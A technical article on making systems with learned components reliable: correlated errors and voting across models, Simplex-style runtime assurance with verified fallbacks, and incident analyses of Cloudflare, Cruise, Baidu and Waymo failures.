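P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose one detector is wrong on 1% of inputs by day and 9% at night, another has the reverse error rates, and half the inputs come from daytime. Both have an average error rate of 5%, but they fail together on 0.09% of inputs, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent.

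### Different versions of a learned component

Machida, and separately Xu and colleagues, have applied this approach to neural networks. In what is often called N-version machine learning, a team trains several models for the same task and combines or compares their outputs. Training another network usually takes less human work than writing another program, but the models may still learn from the same data, which largely serves as their specification.

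Experience with ordinary software suggests that this is a serious weakness. In one experiment that Bishop reviews, only 12 of the 104 faults found were in the shared specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the other faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained were in the specification.

The pedestrian detector from the first section shows which differences between models are useful. Changing only the architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers, may remove errors that depend on how one network processes an image. It doesn't help classify the woman with the bicycle correctly, because all the networks learn from the same 3,000 wrong labels. A model trained on other images with independently written labelling instructions has a good chance of classifying her correctly. But if both models use the same camera, thick fog can hide her from both, while a radar may still detect her.

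A cheaper option is to run one model on several slightly different inputs, such as images from two cameras or the same image at different brightness levels. This can help when an error depends on small details of the input, but wrong labels and missing cases in the training data affect the model's answers on all of the inputs.

Two correct detectors may draw boxes around the same pedestrian that differ by a few pixels, and two correct summaries may share few words. A strict comparison therefore raises many false alarms, while a loose one misses differences that matter. With more than three models, the voting rule also matters. If five models read an invoice as 1,840, 1,840, 1,480, 1,804 and 1,940 euros, no answer has a majority, but consensus voting chooses the most common one, 1,840. *Software reliability through fault-avoidance and fault-tolerance* compared voting methods on 20 versions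 of a program and found that consensus voting was usually preferable when failures were correlated.

Improving the models can make them more alike. Popov and Littlewood point out that comparing two versions during testing may make each more reliable but reduce their diversity. If a team retrains its models only on inputs where they disagree, it will mostly correct errors that the models do not share, because shared errors produce no disagreement and the team never sees them.

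A team can measure shared errors on its own labelled data. If three models each get 5% of 10,000 inputs wrong and their errors are independent, two or more should be wrong on about 73 inputs. A count of 150 would match the earlier example, in which the models share a fifth of their errors. As when testing a monitor, the labels should come from people who did not use the instructions for labelling the training data.

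### Errors that language models share

Language models have made N-version programming much cheaper. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that the cost of writing several versions was a major obstacle and that people are now experimenting with many versions generated by language models. But if one model writes them all, it may misunderstand the specification in the same way each time.

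In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether using models from different companies solves this problem. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong choices |
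|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When both models are wrong, comparing their answers would reveal a problem in only 40% of cases on Helm, versus 67% if they chose wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures are 58% and 87%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for company and, where they knew it, architecture. A team that combines the best available models may therefore gain less diversity than it expects.

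These percentages can't go directly into the voting formula, because they don't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. They may also overstate the problem. Multiple-choice questions often include one tempting wrong answer, which an open question would not suggest. Where the answer key is wrong, good models that all chose the right answer would appear to share an error, which could explain part of the link with accuracy. But the pattern also appeared in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

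Shared errors also affect the common practice of using one language model to judge another. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct and scored other models against them. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers that matched the judge's were counted as correct. It underestimated stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the judge's own answer was wrong. A team that uses a model as a monitor should therefore check it against a sample with known correct answers, separately for each model it monitors.

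### Voting through a million steps

Voting helps less when models share errors, but it can be very effective when errors are mostly random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that made a mistake on 1% of moves would be expected to fail after about 100 moves.

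The researchers used a separate language model call for each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returned one move and the resulting position. They repeated the call until one answer had k more votes than any other, then passed that answer's position to the next step.

For a simple case, suppose each vote is right with probability p, all votes are independent and only one wrong answer is possible. In any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, it has k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. Since this holds for every such pair of sequences, it is also the ratio between the two answers' chances of winning. The right answer therefore wins with probability

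1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The table applies this to a million steps with p = 0.99.

| Required lead k | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no wrong step | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 102 | Practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Increasing the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 adds about a third to the cost and reduces the expected errors by a factor of 99. Because k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, much longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead. Meyerson and colleagues treat a single wrong answer competing with the correct one as the worst case, because several wrong answers would split the wrong votes.

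The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand for answers of normal length, so the researchers calculated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. The system completed every move without an error.

The formula depends heavily on the votes being independent. All the votes came from one model with a little randomness in its choice of words, so the method works only if the model's errors are mostly occasional slips. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time at some step, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time with k = 3 and only 16% with k = 4. One such hard input among a million steps can ruin the whole task, however good the average is.

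In a preliminary test, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sample steps and found none that it got wrong both times. That result rules out frequent repeated errors, but the test could easily have missed a few bad steps in a million. In the full run, some steps had unusually high error rates, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

To reduce repeated errors, the system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. In answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words), the error rate rose to about 10%. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. That number had been much higher than would be expected if errors were independent.

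Small steps also mattered. If each call had to produce 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of the answers would be completely right. With 1,000 moves, almost none would be, and it could take a very long time to get identical answers. A single move is short enough to compare exactly. The researchers also knew the correct move at every step, which is not the case in many practical tasks, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose k before paying for the full run.

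The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Voting corrected mistakes in carrying out the plan but could not have corrected a wrong plan, since every call followed it. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a system that also divides up the task, but they leave open whether important real problems can be divided this way. Voting suits a task like reading the total from an invoice, which is a small step with one right answer. Deciding whether to dispute the invoice is harder to divide, and several models may agree on a bad decision for the same reason.

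## Switching to a simpler fallback

Voting protects a system only if its models rarely make the same mistake. A different design uses one capable learned component to control the system and keeps a much simpler controller ready to take over. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, in which a verified mechanism checks an unverified controller's commands while the system runs and overrides the dangerous ones.

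*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the three parts of the original design. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. The baseline controller may perform badly, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over early enough. A decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and switches to the baseline controller in time. Because the proof does not involve the advanced controller, a team can use a neural network for it and retrain the network without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, keeps this design and describes it as separating capability from authority.

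Like Simplex, a recovery block has a capable version, a simpler one and a test, but it can restore the earlier state if a result fails the test. A moving car can't go back to an earlier state, so Simplex has to test each command before the car carries it out.

The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system calculated that the aircraft was about to crash, without having to detect that the pilot had fainted. It then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

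### When to switch

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The decision module therefore needs to check whether the system is in the recoverable set, not just whether its present state is acceptable. The recoverable set contains the states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on.

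Let s be the state, β(s) the baseline controller's command in that state, and f(s, a) the state one time step after command a. A set R is recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and if

s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R,

which means that the baseline controller never takes the system out of the set. When the advanced controller proposes command a, the decision module must switch if f(s, a) lies outside R. In other words, it checks whether the baseline controller could still keep the system safe if the switch came one step later.

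Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle (all numbers are illustrative). The baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s², and detecting the danger takes 0.3 seconds, during which the car keeps its speed. The distance it needs is

15 × 0.3 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 metres.

The decision module checks ten times a second, and the obstacle is 29 metres away. If the learned controller proposes to hold the speed, the car will be 27.5 metres away at the next check and will need 27 metres to stop, so the command passes. If it proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will be 27.49 metres away, travelling at 15.2 m/s, and will need 27.66 metres to stop. The module rejects this command and brakes immediately.

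Each further 0.2 seconds of delay adds 3 metres to the stopping distance. Waiting for three suspicious images in a row instead of one adds the same distance if the camera delivers ten images a second. An extra 3 metres can matter more than it seems. If the obstacle is 27 metres away and the delay is 0.5 seconds, the car is still moving at about 5.5 m/s, or 20 km/h, when it hits the obstacle.

The calculation also depends on the car's acceleration during the delay and on the road surface. If the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the 0.3 seconds, the car needs about 30 metres to stop. If instead a wet road halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², it needs 49.5 metres. A proof that assumes a dry road does not apply to a wet one, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model.

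For most systems, the recoverable set has no formula as simple as the one for braking distance. Engineers can calculate a set in advance, which makes each check fast. For complex systems, however, this may be impossible, or the set they find may be much smaller than the true one. The decision module can instead simulate the fallback during operation. This makes it easier to allow for a wet road or a moving obstacle, but the forecast becomes less accurate further into the future. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) uses a version for automated vehicles that calculates every position the vehicle could reach. The system switches to the fallback if that region touches an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

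### Switching back

In the original design, the advanced controller stayed off until a person turned it on again. This is safe, but one bad command can end the trip. If the advanced controller instead regains control as soon as the state is recoverable, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which Hobbs and colleagues point out can wear out the machinery and make the ride unpleasant.

Phan and colleagues therefore made the condition for switching back to the learned controller stricter than the condition for leaving it in control. They tested this on a simulated rover that drives at up to 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stay 0.2 metres away from obstacles. At full speed the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake, and the researchers added 0.01 metres for what its sensors might miss. At that speed, the baseline controller takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres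 of an obstacle. It returns control only at a distance of 0.81 metres, which gives the learned controller room for five steps at full speed.

The other method simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control to it only if none of its commands would trigger another switch. Neither method weakens the safety guarantee, because the decision module still checks every command afterwards.

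### What the trigger depends on

A check on distance and speed doesn't require diagnosing the learned controller. It gives the same result whether a dangerous command comes from bad weights, a software bug or an unfamiliar input, so it also works against silent faults. However, it needs accurate distance and speed measurements. If the car measures its speed at the wheels and the distance by radar, wrong weights in the camera network affect neither measurement.

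If the distance comes from the camera network, the same fault can corrupt both the command and the check. When the network fails to detect the person in the dinosaur costume, the nearest reported obstacle may be 200 metres away, and the decision module will accept every command until the collision.

The woman with the bicycle is a less clear case, because the network detects an object in the right place but gives it the wrong label. If the decision module predicts that bicycles will continue along their lane, it will let the car drive on. If it ignores labels and is designed for the possibility that any object could move in any direction at up to 2 m/s, it will brake for her, but also for many cyclists who would have stayed in their lane.

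Another kind of trigger checks the learned perception itself, for example with an out-of-distribution score. It can react when the state estimate is wrong, but like any such monitor, it misses some faults and raises false alarms. An alarm also does not replace the lost information, so a fallback that steers around obstacles is useless if the only map of them comes from the network that has just failed.

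In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) reduced this dependence by measuring the state in other ways. In his demonstration at Collins Aerospace, a network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centreline, and the steering followed that estimate. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance from GPS, ordinary image processing and inertial sensors. The system used GPS by default, image processing if GPS was missing or less accurate, and the inertial sensors if both were unavailable. Fog could affect the network and the image-processing monitor, but not GPS or the inertial sensors.

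The system ordered the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, depending on where it predicted the aircraft would go. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data. Cofer used it to decide when the aircraft could resume after an intervention, so the other monitors could still intervene if this one missed an unfamiliar image.

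Cofer deliberately used poor networks to provoke errors. One was trained only on morning images and run at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. His slides show individual runs without success rates, so they demonstrate that the design can work but not how reliably.

### A fallback plan made before the fault

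*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a fallback for cases where no other sensor can replace the learned perception. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

Their method uses a recovery set, which contains states where the system can remain safe without the learned perception. A drone that has landed in a field no longer needs an obstacle detector, for example, and an aircraft that has stopped on the runway no longer needs to find the centreline. The controller repeats these steps:

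1. It makes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan ends in the recovery set and uses only measurements that do not depend on the network.
2. It makes the first command of both plans identical.
3. If there is no alarm, it carries out that command and makes two new plans.
4. If there is an alarm, it ignores the network's latest estimate and follows the fallback plan from the previous step.

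The plan in the fourth step is still usable because the controller made it before the alarm, when the network's estimate was good enough. The shared first command keeps the system on that plan's path in the meantime. The safety guarantee holds only if the alarm comes no later than the first step at which the perception error exceeds the limit assumed in the plan.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross above a road where it could not safely land. Sinha and colleagues' controller slowed the drone and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it found a safe path across, then chose a landing place on the far side. A controller that looked for an emergency path only after the drone's vision failed came down on the road. These simulations gave the controller a perfect alarm for vision failures, so they tested the planning and not the monitor.

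The researchers tested the complete system on a simulated taxiing aircraft. They trained its perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then tested it in rain, snow and darkness. An autoencoder's reconstruction error triggered the alarm, and the fallback was to brake. A perception error counted as a fault if it exceeded 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900.

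With the allowed risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which it stopped, it would otherwise have left the runway. The other stops weren't needed to keep it on the runway, though some followed a real but harmless perception fault.

The researchers used conformal calibration to set a threshold that limits missed faults rather than false alarms. The guarantee depends on how many faults the calibration runs contain. A 10% limit on missed faults requires at least 10 recorded faults, and a 5% limit requires at least 20. With fewer, the monitor raises an alarm every time. These numbers are small compared with the 40,000 training images, but stricter limits require many more faults. Suppose perception fails once every 1,000 hours and every missed fault is catastrophic. If only one catastrophe is allowed in a billion flight hours, the monitor could miss only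 one fault in a million, so the team would need about a million recorded faults. The guarantee also weakens if operating conditions differ from those in the calibration runs.

### Choosing a fallback

Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier designs that assume a fallback, such as a person taking over, is safe. Every fallback has its own requirements, and the fault that triggers the alarm may already have violated them.

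| Fallback | What it needs in order to work | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Enough distance, working brakes and a safe place to stop | The car stops in a fast lane, or the system is an aircraft in flight |
| Slow down | A component that is reliable enough at low speed, or a problem that soon passes | The network misses the obstacle at any speed |
| Simpler model | Usable inputs and errors that differ from the first model's | The same fog or wrong labels affect both |
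| Fixed rules | Reliable measurements and rules that cover the situation | The rules rely on the failed component's output |
| Person | Time, attention, skill and an explanation of the problem | The alarm comes too late, or the person has stopped paying attention |

For the car in the example, slowing to 10 m/s reduces its stopping distance from 27 to 13 metres. Slowing is often a good first response to an uncertain alarm, because it is less disruptive than a full stop if the alarm turns out to be false. However, the car is still moving, so it still needs some way to detect obstacles.

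A person needs much more distance. If taking over requires 3 seconds, the minimum Sharifi and colleagues assumed, the car travels another 45 metres before it brakes and needs 72 metres in all. A clerk who takes over an invoice has no such deadline, so a person is a much better fallback for the invoice reader than for the car.

As long as a late payment does little harm, a rule that holds every flagged payment is a more reliable fallback for the invoice reader than the older program, which has trouble reading the same bad scans.

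Sometimes stopping prevents only one kind of harm. Phan and colleagues also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, a controller that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose dangerously. The fallback is to turn off the pump, but this cannot undo a dose already given, so the decision module has to reject an excessive dose in advance. It calculates whether glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. This protects the patient from low glucose, but leaving the pump off for too long would let glucose rise too high.

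### The cost of caution

A common criticism of Simplex is that a cautious decision module underuses the capable controller. Lazarus (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, warns that recovery controllers are very likely to disrupt the system's task, so designers have to balance safety against efficiency.

The braking example shows how large the loss can be. With 35 metres of clear road ahead, the car can drive at about 17 m/s if it can brake at 5 m/s². If the designer always assumes a wet road and braking at 2.5 m/s², the limit is 12.5 m/s, even in dry weather. Measuring the road's grip would recover much of the lost speed, but the system's safety would then depend on that measurement.

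Several designs try to reduce this drawback. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives switching conditions that are quick to calculate. On a detailed model of a microgrid, a small local electricity network, the system took control from a neural controller only shortly before a safety violation became unavoidable. It kept the simulated microgrid safe even when the researchers manipulated the neural controller's inputs. Switching this late requires an accurate model of the system.

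Another way to lose less performance is to use a more capable fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the baseline controller with checks during operation, so the baseline controller can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

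A system can also adjust a command instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the requested one. In the braking example, where the learned controller requested an acceleration of 2 m/s² from a distance of 29 metres, such a filter would allow about 1.5 m/s² instead of braking. But the car would then be at the edge of the recoverable set and would have to brake at the next check.

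Phan and colleagues reduced the number of switches by retraining the learned controller whenever the baseline controller was in charge. The baseline controller took over in only 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs. In those runs it was in control for an average of about 156 steps, or 16 seconds, which is longer than an average run by the learned controller alone.

The researchers then tested the controller without protection from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After about 71,000 retraining updates, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. Adding 3 million samples of ordinary training helped much less. For the artificial pancreas, the researchers deliberately began with a badly trained controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the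 remaining 9,600.

These results come from simulations in which the controllers had accurate information about the state, and the rover's obstacles stayed in the same places throughout. They are good evidence that retraining can reduce switching in familiar conditions, but cars regularly encounter unfamiliar conditions.

A learned controller can become permanently dependent on its fallback if its training leaves out the mistakes that the fallback corrects. In another test, Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum. When the system replaced each unrecoverable command and trained the controller on the replacement, the trained controller proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs. When the researchers instead penalised the original command during training, the controller proposed no unrecoverable commands in testing.

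### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM's aviation standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers show before use that a function meets its safety requirements. It covers complex functions that lack design-time assurance, and gives the example of commercial products not developed to aerospace standards.

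The standard defines the components of a runtime assurance system and sets requirements for determining its safe boundaries and its coverage. Most importantly, ASTM requires these components to meet the level of design assurance that a safety assessment sets. The learned function may lack assurance, but the monitor, the switch and the fallback must be trustworthy enough for the harm a failure could cause. A team can't meet this requirement by adding a second unverified network as a monitor.

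According to Cofer, the aim is for the US aviation regulator to accept such monitors as sufficient, so that a developer can improve the learned function without having the whole aircraft recertified.

Researchers have also tested these systems outside simulation. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a way for a test aircraft to avoid an intruder aircraft. A runtime assurance system predicted the paths of both aircraft and chose between the plans. The tests included a deliberately defective network. Ancel (2024) reports NASA flight tests of drones with safety functions that ran independently of an unassured autopilot and could start an emergency manoeuvre automatically or through a pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*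 (2024) used drones to test neural controllers intended for inspecting spacecraft. Such demonstrations can reveal practical problems that a simulation omits, but they are far too short to show that a system meets the failure rates aviation requires.

Cofer also raises the more basic difficulty that it may be impossible to build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. Conventional programs can use GPS and inertial sensors to keep an aircraft on a runway, but no comparably simple program can recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. A designer can instead use radar to measure the distance to any object without identifying it, and limit the car's speed so that it can always stop within the radar's reliable range.

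## What happens when the fault is not identified

Unlike the Simplex check on distance and speed, many systems choose their response based on what seems to have gone wrong. If they misjudge this, they may raise no alarm, respond to the wrong problem, stop everywhere at once, or ask people more questions than they can answer. Large systems in public use have failed in each of these ways since 2023.

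### One bad file, two results

Cloudflare passes web traffic between its customers' websites and their visitors. One of its learned components gives each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it, and customers can block requests that score low. The model reads a file that lists the traits of a request it uses, called features. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network.

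Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the model's feature file did not specify a database, so after the change it returned duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file over the 200-feature limit of the software that loaded it.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles their traffic, to a new one. In the new version, the limit check returned an error that no code handled, so the program crashed and visitors saw an error page. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Websites that blocked low scores therefore blocked real visitors, while websites that did not use the score were unaffected.

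The zeros were a silent fault. Zero is a valid score, so a website could not detect the fault from a single score, but a monitor could have detected it from many scores together. Suppose, for illustration, that a website receives 1,000 requests a minute and 20% of them normally score zero. The chance of 50 zeros in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁵, so a monitor that checked for such a run would detect the fault within three seconds.

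A better design also distinguishes "no score" from "a score of zero". When the model can't run, the proxy should return "unknown", and each customer should decide in advance what to do with unscored visitors. Letting them in is called failing open, and blocking them is called failing closed. If 8,000 people and 2,000 bots visit in an hour, failing open admits 2,000 bots and failing closed turns away 8,000 people. A newspaper would probably fail open, while a shop selling scarce concert tickets might ask unscored visitors to solve a puzzle.

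According to Cloudflare's timeline, an automated test detected the crashes in the new version at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but the cause was hard to identify. The permission change had reached only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This made the team suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, also went down by coincidence and strengthened the suspicion. The team did not concentrate on restoring an earlier file until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors. It then took 53 minutes to get a good file to the whole network.

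The diagnosis would have been much less urgent if the software had, by default, checked each new file against the limit before using it and kept the previous file if the check failed. Cloudflare has since said that it will treat its own configuration files as cautiously as files from users. A size check would still accept a file with 60 wrong features, so the software would also need a monitor on the scores.

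### A run-over classified as a side impact

A system that acts on a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than one that does nothing. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco. A human-driven car in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The times in the table are relative to the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

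| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking immediately would avoid her |
| −0.41 | The software predicts a collision with something it has not identified |
| −0.25 | It sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
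| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software slow the car to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car either pulled out of traffic or stayed where it was after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this collision as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over.

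The car's software had little good information about the pedestrian. Koopman notes that the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, and the software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. A side camera showed her legs throughout the dragging, but the software did not recognise them as part of a trapped person. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken parts would not have helped.

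Moving the car with a person underneath does far more harm than blocking a lane for a few minutes. If the harm is, say, 10,000 times as great, the car should move only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. The car had just hit an object that its software was programmed to treat as a possible pedestrian, so such confidence was impossible to justify.

Waiting for a person would have taken little time. The remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had started moving after a twentieth of a second. Koopman recommends a short wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. In a shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because the public had criticized its cars for blocking traffic.

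A much cruder monitor ended the dragging. The trapped pedestrian made a wheel spin, and the software detected that the car could no longer move accurately and slowed it to a stop, without identifying the cause. Without that stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. It recalled 950 units of the software and said that, with its update, the car would have stayed where it was. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 105 days and 100 million in just under three years. A fleet operator should therefore expect such a collision, even though any single car would almost certainly never have one.

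### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

A system can respond the same way to every fault it cannot diagnose, usually by stopping. This avoids acting on a wrong diagnosis, but it creates new dangers if many vehicles stop at once.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 cars. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides. The emergency button did not connect him to anyone, and calls from the rear screen kept cutting off. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the side of the road, but he was still afraid to get out.

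The police reported no injuries. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* says that several other vehicles were involved in rear-end collisions.

It is still unclear what the cars' software detected. Staff told passengers that the network was at fault. 凤凰网's July article *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. NOWnews, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had instead ordered moving cars to stop and collect data. Carscoops attributes this version to an unnamed source and puts the number of cars at around 200.

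The police notice mentions only a system failure. NOWnews reported that officials expected to finish their investigation by the end of May. But in September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. The reported explanation, lost contact with the cloud, is therefore unconfirmed.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the cars lost contact, they needed a way to continue safely on their own. If engineers sent the order, the cars carried it out, and a better response to lost contact would not have helped. In that case, the company should have sent the order to a few cars first. If it had started with five cars and waited ten minutes, five would have blocked traffic instead of a hundred or more. Under either explanation, it would have helped if each car had checked that its location was suitable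 before stopping.

China has since adopted a mandatory safety standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers cars that need a driver ready to take over (level 3) and cars that need no driver within set areas (level 4). According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, these cars must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver and must meet requirements for when and how they carry out a minimal risk strategy.

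The most specific report about lost communication is 凤凰网's paraphrase of the draft submitted for approval in June. According to that paraphrase, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must carry out a reasonable control strategy and not leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance, but its article quotes no clause on lost communication, so a manufacturer should check the final wording.

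The word "reasonable" also leaves open whether a stop in a traffic lane is enough. The February draft was more specific about level 3 cars whose driver does not respond to a takeover request. According to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), the minimal risk strategy could move such a car somewhere it would not obstruct traffic before stopping it.

### Too many questions at once

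Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped moving during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, even though they can recognise a dark traffic signal. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver has to stop first. Occasionally, a car also sends a request for a person to confirm that it is making the safest choice.

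The power cut affected nearly a third of the city, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. So many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that the requests piled up, and cars waiting for a response added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that 800 cars each ask for help 0.1 times an hour and each request takes an operator one minute. These 80 requests an hour keep 1.3 operators busy on average. If a power cut raises the rate to 6 requests per car per hour, the resulting 4,800 requests an hour keep 80 operators busy.

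Suppose ten operators are on duty. On an ordinary day this seems far more than necessary, since three operators would keep the average wait to about 7 seconds, and ten or more requests would arrive in the same minute less than once a year. But these figures assume that the cars ask for help independently of one another, and in a power cut they do not.

During the power cut, each car drives for about ten minutes before it needs an operator's help. The ten operators together answer ten requests a minute, so ten cars a minute start moving again, each for another ten minutes. In the long run, only 100 cars are moving at any time, and the other 700 each wait about 70 minutes. The fleet gets close to this state quickly, with more than half of the cars stuck after the first ten minutes. Doubling the operators to 20 would still leave 600 cars waiting for 30 minutes each.

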